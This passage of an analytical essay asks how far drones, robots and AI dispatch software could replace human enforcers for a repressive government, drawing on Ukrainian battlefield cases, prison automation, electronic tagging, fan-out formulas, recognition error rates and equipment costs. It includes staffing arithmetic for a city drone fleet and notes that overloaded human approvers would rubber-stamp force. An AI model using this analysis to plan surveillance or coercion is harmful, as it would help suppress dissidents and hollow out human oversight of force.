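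| Restrain | Threats have kept people lying still | Holding or handcuffing anyone who resists |
| Transport | Drones have led captives on foot, and a ground robot has carried one | Getting an unwilling or badly injured person aboard |
| Register | Software matches faces to records | Taking fingerprints from someone who refuses |
| Guard | Cameras, electric locks and patrol robots watch cells | Stopping fights and suicides |
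| Feed and treat | Ground robots have carried food to soldiers; automated stations test urine for drugs | Nursing, and feeding someone who can't or won't eat |

In most rows, machines are enough if the person cooperates. Soldiers in Ukraine have cooperated with machines further into the process of arrest, transport and custody than one might expect.

### Surrendering to a machine

Ukraine opened a hotline called "I Want to Live" in September 2022 for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) describes the procedure. The soldier contacts the hotline and goes to an agreed place. When a quadcopter appears, he faces it with both hands raised, and its operator moves it up and down to accept the surrender. He then follows the drone until he meets Ukrainian soldiers. The defence ministry reported 1.2 million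 inquiries within a few months, but the article cites only one surrender that the ministry had confirmed on video.

Later surrenders mostly happened during fighting. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, drone operators dropped a handwritten note telling Ruslan Anitin, a conscript who had worked at a Russian penal colony, to surrender and follow the drone, which he did (DroneXL (2023)).

Ground robots have taken part in capturing soldiers since 2025. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that two Russians in a trench in the Kharkiv region that summer wrote an offer to surrender on a piece of cardboard, and that aerial drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines. Neighbouring Ukrainian units had already failed twice to take the position. The brigade published its video on 9 July without dating the operation (The Kyiv Independent (2025)).

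In January 2026, near Lyman, three Russian soldiers walked up one by one to a robot carrying a machine gun, took off their gear and lay down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the robot autonomous. The Lowy Institute describes it as remotely piloted, which is more likely, since few of Ukraine's ground robots can even drive themselves. The difference may not matter much to the person surrendering. In another case, soldiers surrendered when they heard a machine gun nearby, without knowing that a robot was firing it (Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026)).

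Khomenko (2026), in *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*, quotes Ukraine's defence minister as saying that more than 100 Russians had surrendered to drone units that winter. The largest recent capture involved machines less directly. In September 2026, during an offensive called Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine said it took more than 250 prisoners. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that aircraft dropped armed robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines during the offensive, though they could not verify the surrender. In the army's video, Ukrainian soldiers guard a long line of men on foot and make them hold a roll call. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the corps's chief of staff says that commanders ordered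 whole units to surrender because they were encircled and starving. Robots may have helped to encircle the Russians, but hunger and orders from their own officers probably did more to make them surrender.

In all these cases the captive did the physical work of the arrest himself by disarming, keeping still and walking to his guards. He did so because he would probably die if he stayed, and because the people waiting at the other end would feed him and might exchange him. Operators watched him on the way, and soldiers took him into custody. A legal analysis in Articles of War compares a drone operator to a lone infantryman sent to escort prisoners, but notes that an unarmed drone may be unable to stop an escape, and that a force with only drones would have trouble feeding, clothing and treating its captives.

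A drone can't protect a captive very well. In January 2026, four Russians left a dugout and followed orders from a Ukrainian drone's loudspeaker. A Russian drone attacked them as they walked, and only two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026). That same month, Ukraine's security service used a ground robot to carry a prisoner away from the front, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reports. Ukrainian forces had already captured him, and others received him when the robot arrived.

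A dissident has less to gain by surrendering than these soldiers, who left a dugout for a safer place, because he would be leaving his home for a cell. He might still walk to the van if a drone would otherwise kill him. But if the government clearly wants him alive, perhaps because he knows the names of other organisers, he can sit down and expect the drone not to fire. Tear gas would make sitting there unpleasant, but it wouldn't get him into the van.

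Most suspects would not go that far, and a government could avoid fetching many of them by ordering them to report to a police station. Suppose it orders 1,000 suspects to report and 900 obey. If bringing in each of the other 100 takes four officers three hours, the job takes 1,200 officer-hours, instead of the 12,000 needed to fetch all 1,000. The government must still look after all 1,000 prisoners.

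### Prison robots and prison staff

South Korea tried a robot guard in a prison in Pohang in 2012. Los Angeles Times' *South Korean robot prison guards* (2011) reported a project cost of $864,000 and a planned trial of one month. The robots were to patrol the corridors at night, using cameras and other sensors to detect trouble in the cells. *Robot guards being tested in South Korea* (Yirka, 2012) explains that the robots would alert human guards, who would deal with the trouble. A professor on the project said that the machines were helpers and were not meant to crack down on violent prisoners.

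South Korea's prison policy for 2026 to 2030 keeps the same division of labour. Software will look for signs of violence, self-harm and escape, while people will decide on treatment and parole (The Korea Times' *Inside Korea's plan for AI-aided prisons* (2026)).

In September 2026 the Singapore Prison Service (2026) announced PROTECT, a robot that patrols set routes and streams video and sound to a control centre. If prisoners fight and ignore an officer's orders over the loudspeaker, the officer can use the robot's acoustic device, light or irritant spray on them from a distance. The robot is still being trialled. The service has not announced any way for it to pull prisoners apart, and officers remain responsible for whatever happens next.

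Singapore has probably saved more labour by removing tasks than by giving them to robots. More than 90 percent of prisoners' court hearings now take place by video, at 80 to 90 a day, so officers no longer have to escort those prisoners to court, according to another release by the Singapore Prison Service (2026). In a smaller example, three officers used to spend up to half an hour on a headcount three times a day, and in 2018 the service expected face recognition to cut each count to 10 minutes (South China Morning Post's *New tech system to detect prison fights, multi-use wrist tags for inmates*).

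In GovInsider's *Singapore wants a prison without guards*, Soh Wai Wah, then head of the prison service, says that he does not plan to cut staffing and admits that he chose the phrase "prison without guards" to provoke. He wanted officers to spend less time on patrol and more on rehabilitation. In *Technology Implementation Case*, Fernandez describes a service that already had too few staff for its prisoners, even after their number had fallen from about 17,000 to 10,000.

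Hong Kong has the clearest figures for staffing before and after automation. It opened its first "smart prison" in 2021 and has since introduced more of the technology elsewhere. The Hong Kong Correctional Services Department had 6,932 staff posts in 2018, and a newer department fact sheet lists 7,193. The technology has not shrunk the workforce, but it may have prevented a larger increase, since the number of prisoners also rose. In 2026 a legislator asked how much staff time a HK$5.48 million drone patrol system for six maximum-security prisons would save each year. The department replied in *Examination of Estimates of Expenditure 2026-27* (2026) that the system would partly reduce patrol time and free officers for other work, but it gave no figure.

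Hong Kong held about 10,000 prisoners at the end of 2024 and had roughly seven staff posts for every ten of them. At that ratio, a government that imprisoned 1 percent of a city of 10 million would need about 72,000 prison staff.

In San Pedro prison in La Paz, Bolivia, guards have traditionally kept mostly to the gate and the outer walls while prisoners run the inside, including shops and a market for cells. A cruel ruler could surround a camp with cameras and fixed guns, leave food at the gate and let the prisoners organise the rest. This is probably the closest existing machines could come to running a prison by themselves. Many prisoners would die of violence or untreated illness, and the ruler would have trouble getting a particular prisoner out for questioning or trial.

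### Tags, phone checks and house arrest

Electronic monitoring avoids most of the work of custody because the person feeds, washes and houses himself. An ankle tag reports its position using satellite navigation and the mobile network, or signals to a box in the home to show whether the wearer is there. Cutting the strap sets off an alarm. Singapore had 8,336 people in prison in 2024 and another 2,498 serving sentences in the community (Free Malaysia Today, *Singapore cuts annual inmate numbers by two-thirds with rehab focus*, 2025). *Rehabilitation in the Digital Age* (Safie, 2026) describes Singapore's newest monitoring system, which checks the wearer's identity by biometrics and lets officers supervise him through a phone app.

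Other countries monitor many more people. England and Wales had about 20,000 people wearing electronic tags in spring 2025. The American immigration agency, ICE, was monitoring roughly 180,000 that summer. About 24,000 of them wore ankle monitors, and most of the others checked in with an app that compares a selfie with a stored photograph. ICE said monitoring cost under $4.20 a day per person, compared with about $152 for detention.

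Absconding rates depend heavily on whom an agency counts. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that over 99 percent of people under ICE's closer form of supervision had attended their hearings, and over 95 percent had attended the final one, which could order their removal. But these figures leave out anyone who had already dropped out of the programme. A 2006 study of 75,661 offenders confined to their homes in Florida found that those with electronic tags were less likely to abscond than those without. The people ICE supervised had a chance to win their cases by staying, and the Florida offenders had a chance to avoid prison, so a dissident facing ten years in a labour camp might have more reason to run than either group.

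When someone cuts a tag, the software detects it at once, but a person still has to find the wearer. In November 2025 Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro, under house arrest in Brasília, used a soldering iron on his ankle monitor. The alarm sounded just after midnight, officers came to replace the device, and federal police arrested him at about six in the morning. Officers had to go to him even though he was elderly, easily recognised and in a guarded house.

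Electronic tags and human guards can both fail to prevent escape from house arrest. The Russian journalist Marina Ovsyannikova, who walked onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war poster in 2022, fled house arrest in Moscow with her daughter that autumn. She left on a weekend because she expected a slower response, cut off her tag on the way, changed cars several times and reached France. In April 2012 Chen Guangcheng, a blind Chinese lawyer, escaped house arrest by climbing the wall around his home, although dozens of men were guarding it.

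A government could use an electronic tag to punish the wearer as well as track him. Since the 1990s, American courts and prisons have used belts that let an officer give the wearer an electric shock by remote control. Officers would need to handle the wearer mainly to fit the belt, and after that, fear of a shock would mostly keep him obedient. This is perhaps the best argument that cheap machines could provide custody. But the belt works only if the wearer cannot remove it or block its signal, and if he did, somebody would have to collect him.

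### How close humanoids are to holding someone

No public demonstration appears to show a humanoid restraining a person who is really trying to get away. In May 2025, Unitree humanoids fought in a kickboxing tournament in Hangzhou. They weighed about 35 kg each and often fell over, and people controlled them from the ringside. Restraining a person is harder than punching another robot, because it requires holding a moving body firmly enough to control it and gently enough not to injure it.

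Care robots come closer in one respect because they handle human bodies. In early 2025, researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo showed a 150 kg humanoid called AIREC rolling a man onto his side, as a nurse would to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. The man lay still and did not resist, yet the project's leader did not expect the robot to be ready for nursing until around 2030.

ISO/TS 15066, the international guidance for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, limits how hard a machine may press on each part of the body. The limit is 140 newtons on the chest, about the weight of 14 kg, and 65 newtons on the face. An 80 kg officer who puts half his weight on a struggling suspect presses with nearly 400 newtons. A robot that kept to the limits could hardly hold an adult who fought back. Exceeding them would require a different safety case, which nobody seems to have made.

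A factory robot can stop in an emergency by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot that does so may lose its balance and fall on the person it is holding. In 2025 an ISO working group was still drafting a standard for robots that have to balance. Restraint is dangerous even when trained people do it. The Associated Press counted more than 1,000 people in the United States who died over a decade after police used force that was not meant to kill, and officers had held many of them face down.

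As of late 2026, humanoids that can restrain people safely are therefore probably years away, although robot software is improving quickly. A government that accepted broken bones could start earlier by using a heavy machine to pin people down, but this would kill some prisoners it wanted alive.

### Ignoring people or killing them

According to this argument, a regime that could not detain people could only ignore or kill anyone who defied it. Ignoring them would encourage others, and killing them might bring out a bigger crowd, as in Dhaka.

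Governments have many penalties between these two, including fines and the blocks on accounts and travel described earlier. They can also threaten relatives. Chinese police announced in 2022 that they had "persuaded" 230,000 people suspected of fraud to return from abroad in little over a year. The rights group Safeguard Defenders found that local authorities had pressured families, for instance by keeping suspects' children out of school. Many suspects returned without an officer touching them, though police were waiting when they arrived.

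Exile removes opponents for good and costs little, but it fails if they refuse to leave. In September 2020 masked men seized Maria Kalesnikava, a leader of the protests in Belarus, on a street in Minsk and drove her to the Ukrainian border. She tore up her passport and climbed out of the car, so Ukraine could not admit her. The government put her in prison, and a court later sentenced her to 11 years.

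The ruler thus has to choose between ignoring and killing only those people who resist every lesser penalty, and they may be few. In the example of the banned march, 200 of the 10,000 marchers sat down and refused to move. If fines, dismissals and pressure on their families worked on nine in ten of them, 20 would remain. At Hong Kong's ratio, holding 20 people takes about 15 staff, enough to fill three posts around the clock. A ruler who could use machines to frighten everyone else would need only a small prison, and could choose its guards carefully. The argument is much stronger when a ruler faces thousands of such people at once.

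He would also give up a good deal by killing those 20, because living prisoners are useful to regimes. Interrogators can learn from them who else was involved. A prisoner can confess on television, and his family may keep quiet while he might still come home. Prisoners can also work. In 2024 an average of 4,891 prisoners a day worked in Hong Kong's prisons, producing goods and services worth HK$465 million, according to the Hong Kong Correctional Services Department. The department also runs a programme to give people imprisoned for "radical" offences a stronger sense of national identity.

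Prisoners are also useful for bargaining. Ukrainian officials value captured Russians partly because they can exchange each one for a Ukrainian held by Russia. Kalesnikava spent five years in custody before Belarus released her and 122 others in December 2025, in a deal under which the United States lifted its sanctions on potash, one of Belarus's main exports.

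## How much drones must do without a pilot

A ruler whose machines can't arrest anybody might still need far fewer enforcers, because most people obey without being physically forced. But remotely piloted drones still need willing pilots. In the earlier example, watching a whole city from the air took more than 1,200 pilots, enough people to staff a small police force. How far that number can fall depends on how much of the pilot's job software can do.

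### The parts of a pilot's job

Stable flight is the easiest part. Ordinary autopilots hold a small drone level, follow a route and land.

Where jamming blocks satellite signals, some Ukrainian drones navigate by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite pictures, as described in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Ground robots do less on their own. One Ukrainian maker's machines drive themselves only across short stretches where the radio link fails.

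Spotting and tracking have improved quickly. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that software used in combat recognises targets from about 1 km away on average, up from 300 metres. These targets are mostly military equipment. Recognising a particular person is much harder from the air than at a metro gate. The Chinese net-firing robot reacts to a raised knife, according to its maker, but no public test shows a drone reliably telling peaceful from violent people in a crowd.

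People still make most decisions to attack. In June 2026, a Ukrainian interceptor drone automated 95 percent of the work of destroying a Russian attack drone, and its operator only had to click once, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The Hornet, an attack drone, normally suggests targets for an operator to confirm, but The Insider's *General AI* reports that it chooses a target and attacks by itself if it loses contact. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. It is unclear how many chose their own targets.

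Coordinating many drones is the least developed part of drone autonomy. In a true swarm, the drones share information and adjust to one another without an operator. The head of electronic warfare in Ukraine's armed forces said in July 2026 that software for this existed but was "not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan (2026), in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). Simpler software for flying drones in groups is in regular use. One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year, usually with three drones and at most eight, although it had been tested with as many as 25 (Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*).

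### Better hits, but still many pilots

In Ukraine, autonomy has had its clearest effect at the end of a flight, when jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. CSIS reports that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

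The two sets of figures roughly agree, since a drone that succeeds 15 percent of the time takes almost seven attempts per hit on average, and one that succeeds 75 percent of the time takes 1.3. But CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who may have described better results than usual. A developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* claims that automatic locking makes an ordinary drone two to four times as effective, which is a smaller gain.

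Like ground robots, aerial drones can avoid jamming by unreeling a fibre-optic cable. This helps an army that is losing its radio links, but not a ruler who is worried about relying on pilots, because a pilot still steers every drone.

Terminal guidance doesn't remove the pilot either, but it makes pilots easier to replace. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Training an operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks, according to *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. If its police pilots walked out, a government could therefore have loyal party members flying the drones the next day, provided the technicians stayed.

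The war in Ukraine still uses many people. Ukraine has trained tens of thousands of operators of unmanned systems in four years, according to *Supporting and integrating Ukraine’s unmanned systems training into Europe’s Security Architecture* (Gill and Matlack, 2026). Russia's drone forces had 101,000 members in April 2026 and planned to reach 165,500 by the end of the year, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures (Kyiv Independent, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*, 2026). Not all of them are pilots, and an army at war tends to use any labour it saves to fly more missions, so we can't infer from these totals how few people a government would need to watch one city.

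Data on individual crews are more useful. The founder of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes software for flying drones in groups, told Defense One (2025) that the company had cut the crew needed for a mission from nine people to three. If these were typical three-drone missions, that is still one person per drone. He also said that one operator could control 20 or more drones, but that preparing each drone by hand keeps the real number lower (Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025)). A police drone that charges itself in a dock would avoid much of that preparation.

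### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots one person can run at the same time fan-out, which is another name for the operator ratio. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. For identical robots doing separate jobs,

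fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can be left alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its operator can look after three others in the meantime. That makes four robots in total, a fan-out of 4. A robot steered by hand can hardly be left alone, so its fan-out is close to 1.

The heavy bomber drones of Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, fly more than 25 minutes each way without a pilot's help. A pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. If a pilot can leave a drone alone for 50 minutes and needs to attend to it for five, the fan-out formula gives 11 drones per pilot. In practice, the unit assigns up to five bombers to a pilot.

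A gap like this is normal, because the formula gives an upper limit. Operators need time to work out what is happening each time they switch drones, and they check on a robot earlier than they need to if they don't trust it. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common fan-out models in *Fan-Out Revisited* and found that both overestimated how many robots people could manage. The more a person misjudged how long a robot could cope alone, the further the number they could manage fell below the limit.

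Several drones can also need help at the same moment. Suppose one person runs ten drones, and each needs a minute of attention in every ten. The formula allows this, but if the requests come at random, two or more drones will need the operator at once about 26 percent of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would keep a shared operator busy for 9 to 31 percent of the time, and also warns that averages do not show simultaneous alerts. In a riot the requests would not be random, because the same surge in the crowd would set off many alerts together.

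Published limits on how many machines one person can control vary widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts an early study of simulated search robots that found little benefit beyond about eight per person, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work that put the limit at eight to twelve. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* mentions a 2007 prediction that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, and says that one person can now control 100. These numbers are hard to compare because the tasks differ. Sending 100 drones along planned routes takes much less attention than following 100 confrontations in the street.

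### A city fleet of 1,000 drones

Suppose a government has 1,000 drones in docks around its capital. As before, each flies for 30 minutes and charges for 45, so 400 are in the air at any time. Staffing one pilot's seat around the clock takes 4.2 people. The attention times in the table are assumptions.

| What the software does | Time left alone | Time needing attention | Fan-out | Pilots on duty | Pilots employed |
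|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the drone stable | None | Constant | 1 | 400 | 1,680 |
| Also flies the route and holds the camera on a place | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 | 80 | 336 |
| Also tracks people and alerts the pilot to trouble | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 | 40 | 168 |
| Also settles nine alerts in ten | 99 minutes | 1 minute | 100 | 4 | 17 |

Software that flies the route removes the need for 1,344 of the 1,680 pilots, and much of it is already on sale. The last step removes only 151 more, but it may matter most to a ruler because it leaves just 17 people. He could know them all personally, pay them lavishly and watch their families. If each person could manage only half as many drones as the table assumes, he would still need only 34.

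Fan-out falls when trouble starts. On a quiet night, each drone might need a person once every 100 minutes. If crowds gather and each drone needs one every ten minutes, the same fleet requires 40 pilots on duty instead of four, and a staff of 17 can't cover that even if everyone works at once. The government would have to employ enough pilots for its worst week, leave many drones unwatched, or let the software act alone when a mistake could enrage the most people.

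### Recognising people from the air

Software has fewer visual cues for identifying targets in police work than in war. The Hornet's software looks for vehicles of the right size, the black number plates of the Russian military, and the letters V and Z that Russian troops paint on their vehicles. Even for military targets, AI needs thousands of example images before it can reliably tell friend from enemy, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*. Protesters have no uniform or number plate to identify them. A man at the edge of a march may be taking part, watching, or waiting for a bus, and he may switch between these within minutes.

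Identifying him is difficult too. *AG-VPReID* (2025) tested whether software could match people in drone video to the same people filmed on the ground. With the drone at 15 metres, the software ranked the right person first 80.7 percent of the time. This fell to 67.6 percent at 80 metres, within the range where Chula Vista's drones fly, and to 53 percent at 120 metres. When both videos were filmed on the ground, the software succeeded 91.5 percent of the time, or 83.7 percent if the person had changed clothes. Raising the drone from 15 to 80 metres therefore reduced accuracy more than a change of clothes did.

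Results on other collections of video are worse. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), accuracy fell from 36 percent at 10 metres to 15.9 percent at 15 metres. In a contest on footage from extreme distances, the best entry matched people from aerial to ground video 37.8 percent of the time, and from one aerial video to another 25.4 percent of the time (*VReID-XFD* (2026)). The collections differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that a system that works well in one place may not in another. Better zoom lenses would help. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) says that aerial footage is very hard even for humans, so handing the job back to a pilot would not solve the problem.

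But a government can track people from the air and identify them from the ground. A drone can follow a marcher until he passes a street camera or a metro gate, as analysts in Baltimore did with planes. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* similarly recommends aerial video for finding and locating people, and ground video for identifying them. Drones are therefore much more useful in a city that already has cameras at ground level.

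### False alarms in a crowd

These tests are mostly easier than a police search would be, because the person in the drone video is known to be somewhere in the ground footage. In a real crowd, almost no one is on the list of wanted people, and the software has to recognise that. Developers therefore also measure how many wanted people the software misses at a fixed rate of false alarms, as *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) explains.

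Even a low rate of false alarms produces many errors when few people in the crowd are wanted. If the software catches a share h of the wanted people, wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, and a share b of the crowd is wanted, the chance that a flagged person really is wanted is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose all twenty organisers attend the banned march of 10,000 people. Software that identifies 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 16 organisers and about 100 other people, so only 14 percent of its alerts would be right.

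With a stricter setting, the software raises fewer false alarms but misses more organisers. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the others and caught half the organisers, it would flag ten organisers and ten other people. But a government that scanned a million residents a day at that setting would still get about 1,000 false alarms daily.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alert. One person checking each of the 116 alerts on a screen for 30 seconds would finish in about an hour, though on blurred footage the reviewer might do little better than the software. If two officers spent five minutes stopping each person, the job would take about 19 officer-hours. A drone that gassed or shot everyone flagged would need no reviewer or officers, but for every organiser it attacked, it would also attack about six people who weren't on the list. Each of the six would have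 friends who knew he had been attacked despite staying off the list.

### Rules that need less recognition

A ruler who doesn't care who gets hurt could rely on indiscriminate fear. His drones would only need to detect people, which is far easier than identifying them. Present technology is probably good enough for that, but, as in Kherson, the fear might empty the streets without making anyone obey.

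A government can also choose rules that are easy for machines to enforce. During a curfew, a drone doesn't have to distinguish protesters from passers-by, since anyone outdoors is breaking the rule. Nurses and bakers could carry a phone with a permit, and software could check whether a permitted phone was at the spot where a drone detected a person. False alarms would then come mainly from dead batteries and forgotten phones. Unlike in Kherson, people who obeyed would generally be safe.

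A curfew is the best case for governing by drone with today's autonomy, but it can't last all day for long because people have to go to work. By day the government would again need to tell a march from a queue, though it could close particular squares and treat anybody inside them as an offender. Protesters would presumably gather somewhere else, and each new closure would leave residents less of the city to use.

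### AI as dispatcher

The fleet with only 17 pilots needs software that can settle nine in ten alerts. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could do this. It could decide which drone to send, replace one whose battery is low, compare the video with other records, and refer only the doubtful cases to a person.

Comparing records could remove many false alarms. If phone data confirmed nine in ten of the organisers flagged at the march and ruled out nine in ten of the people flagged by mistake, about 14 correct alerts and ten false ones would remain of the original 116. The share of correct alerts would rise from 14 to 59 percent. The check would miss an organiser who left his phone at home.

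Parts of such a dispatcher already work in Ukraine. The Insider reports that the army's Delta system collects and analyses drone video and distributes targets among neighbouring units. A planning program called PRISMA uses data from earlier missions to identify where Russian air defences are weak, and can process thousands of drone routes at once. Software from the American company Palantir uses language models to answer a commander's questions, propose several courses of action and forecast their results. People still choose among these proposals, but *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

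Nobody appears to have published a trial of an AI agent running a police drone fleet over a hostile crowd. Evidence from war is an imperfect substitute, because an army can measure success in destroyed vehicles, while a police agent would have to judge whether a crowd was calming down and whether gas would scatter it or bring out the neighbours. The agent's mistakes could also spread faster than those of a sergeant, who affects only one street, because it might send the same wrong order to 400 drones.

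Human approval would be a weak safeguard on a busy night. If one person supervises 100 drones and each sends a request every 100 minutes, he gets about one request a minute. If each sends one every ten minutes, he has six seconds per request and will probably approve almost anything the software proposes. This would be a serious failure of oversight for police who answer to a court, but a ruler might welcome it because the operator would have little time to develop doubts.

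But each remaining operator would have more power to disrupt the fleet. If one of the 400 pilots steering by hand refuses to go on, the government loses one drone. If one of the four supervisors refuses, 100 drones lose their approval at once, although a loyal replacement could take over quickly. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, writes that mutiny is a solved problem "when robots predominate". A ruler with such a fleet could nearly solve it among his pilots, but only by letting the software use force without human approval or by making sure he always had four people willing to approve it.

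## What drones and humanoids cost and how many are made

An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security, and some humanoids now cost less than a family car. These prices make a machine police force look affordable almost anywhere, but they don't include the cost of watching a city for a year.

### From millions of drones to thousands of humanoids

Ukraine made a few thousand FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. By early 2026, more than 160 Ukrainian companies could together make over 8 million a year (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026) if the government bought them all. The defence ministry's target for 2026 was just over 7 million drones of every kind, up from more than 4 million in 2025 (Wall, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, 2026). President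 Zelenskyy has since spoken of 10 million a year and a plan for 20 million, TechRadar reports.

Russia's output is less certain. TechRadar repeats an estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, but the figure comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. The United States makes only about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

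Quadrupeds sell in much smaller numbers. The large models described earlier cost $74,000 or more, but most quadrupeds sold are far cheaper. Between 2023 and 2025, Unitree sold 33,294 quadrupeds and took in about 1.4 billion yuan from everything except its 2025 humanoid sales. Its quadrupeds therefore sold for an average of at most 42,000 yuan, or about $5,800. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* also gives a figure of 115,000 quadrupeds, so either output jumped in 2026 or the two totals cover different things.

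Humanoid sales are growing fastest. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 in 2025 and built more than 6,500, according to a Unitree statement (2026). Its Shanghai rival AgiBot also sold more than 5,000, while American makers together sold fewer than 500, Vision of Humanity reports. In the first half of 2026 the world total was about 19,100, up 272 percent on a year earlier, according to a market research firm cited in humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*. AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 in that period and had 43.1 percent of the market, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That would make the world total about 22,500, nearly a fifth more than the research firm's figure.

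Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 167,600 yuan (about $23,500) in the first nine months of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was at most $31,000 per humanoid shipped. These averages include small models, such as the 35 kg kickboxers in Hangzhou, so a robot strong enough to hold an adult would probably cost more.

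### Why a $350 weapon is not a police service

American cities pay far more than $350 for a police drone. DroneXL (2026) reports that Orlando's council was due to vote in February 2026 on a $6.83 million plan for 11 drones. The same money would buy about 19,500 FPV drones at $350 each. The table compares that plan with four other American deals or requests.

| City | Price | Drones | Years | Cost per drone per year |
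|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati, Ohio | $4.8 million | 22 | About 8 | $27,000 |
| Birmingham, Alabama | $1.5 million | 16 | 3 | $31,000 |
| Fresno, California | $149,589 | 1 | 4 | $37,000 |
| Orlando, Florida | $6.83 million | 11 | 9 | $69,000 |
| Lower Merion, Pennsylvania | $375,000 | 1 | 5 | $75,000 |

The Birmingham row is based on the assumption that the contract covers the 16 drones of an earlier pilot programme. BirminghamWatch's *City Council advances drone program to aid Birmingham Police responses* (2026) mentions those drones but does not confirm that the contract covers them. Fresno's price includes a trade-in discount. Two other drones that the city bought at the same time cost $117,000 each with one year of service, according to Farrah (2025), in *Actions pertaining to the Fresno Police Department's technology contract with Axon Enterprises*. Lower Merion's figure is only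 what the police requested, and the township's commissioners were sceptical, according to Sagner (2026), in *Lower Merion police request funds for a ‘first responder’ drone*.

DroneXL (2025) itemizes Cincinnati's contract for 22 drones. Each drone costs $62,343 with its dock, training, warranty and support, so all 22 cost $1.37 million, less than 30 percent of the contract's total. The city also pays $250,000 a year for a radar that warns pilots of other aircraft, and $199,890 a year for the command centre's software, cloud services and maintenance.

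A police drone has to charge itself, fly again within the hour, film well enough to identify people and avoid falling on them. An FPV drone doesn't have to meet these requirements. A soldier carries it to the launch point, flies it once and expects to lose it.

The ban on Chinese parts also raises the price. Diaz (2026) reports in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are hurting cash-strapped police departments* that American police used to buy mostly from the Chinese company DJI, and that federal restrictions on Chinese drones are now raising their costs. One American-made rival costs twice as much as DJI's Matrice 400, according to a summary by DroneXL. City of Spokane's *FIFA Drone Purchase* (2026) lists a Skydio drone without a dock at about $28,000. Halving that price would save $14,000, which is little compared with the $218,000 per drone that Cincinnati will spend over its contract.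 The saving may be larger for a complete system, since DroneXL (2026) argues that DJI's docks cost a fraction of what an American programme does.

A ruler who didn't care about collisions could also drop the radar, which accounts for more than half of Cincinnati's annual bill. He would pay less than an American city for the same surveillance, but still far more than you would expect from the price of FPV drones.

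### The cost of an hour of presence

A fairer way to compare machines with officers is the cost of keeping one of them at a place for an hour:

cost per hour = P / (L × H) + R / H + E + W / n

P is the purchase price, L is the working life in years, and H is the hours of presence a year. R is the yearly cost of repairs, batteries and support, and E is the hourly cost of electricity and computing. W is an operator's hourly cost, and n is the operator ratio.

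The worked example uses these assumptions:

- The officer costs $102,000 a year, including pension and training, and is on duty for 1,700 hours, which makes $60 an hour. Operators cost the same.
- The drone costs what Cincinnati pays and lasts two years in constant use. It spends a third of its time on station, as in the earlier example of one continuous watch, or 2,920 hours a year. The 30-minute flight is at the low end of the 30 to 40 minutes that FireRescue1's *Ariz. city officials consider drones as first responders for fire, police calls* (2026) gives for Skydio's X10.
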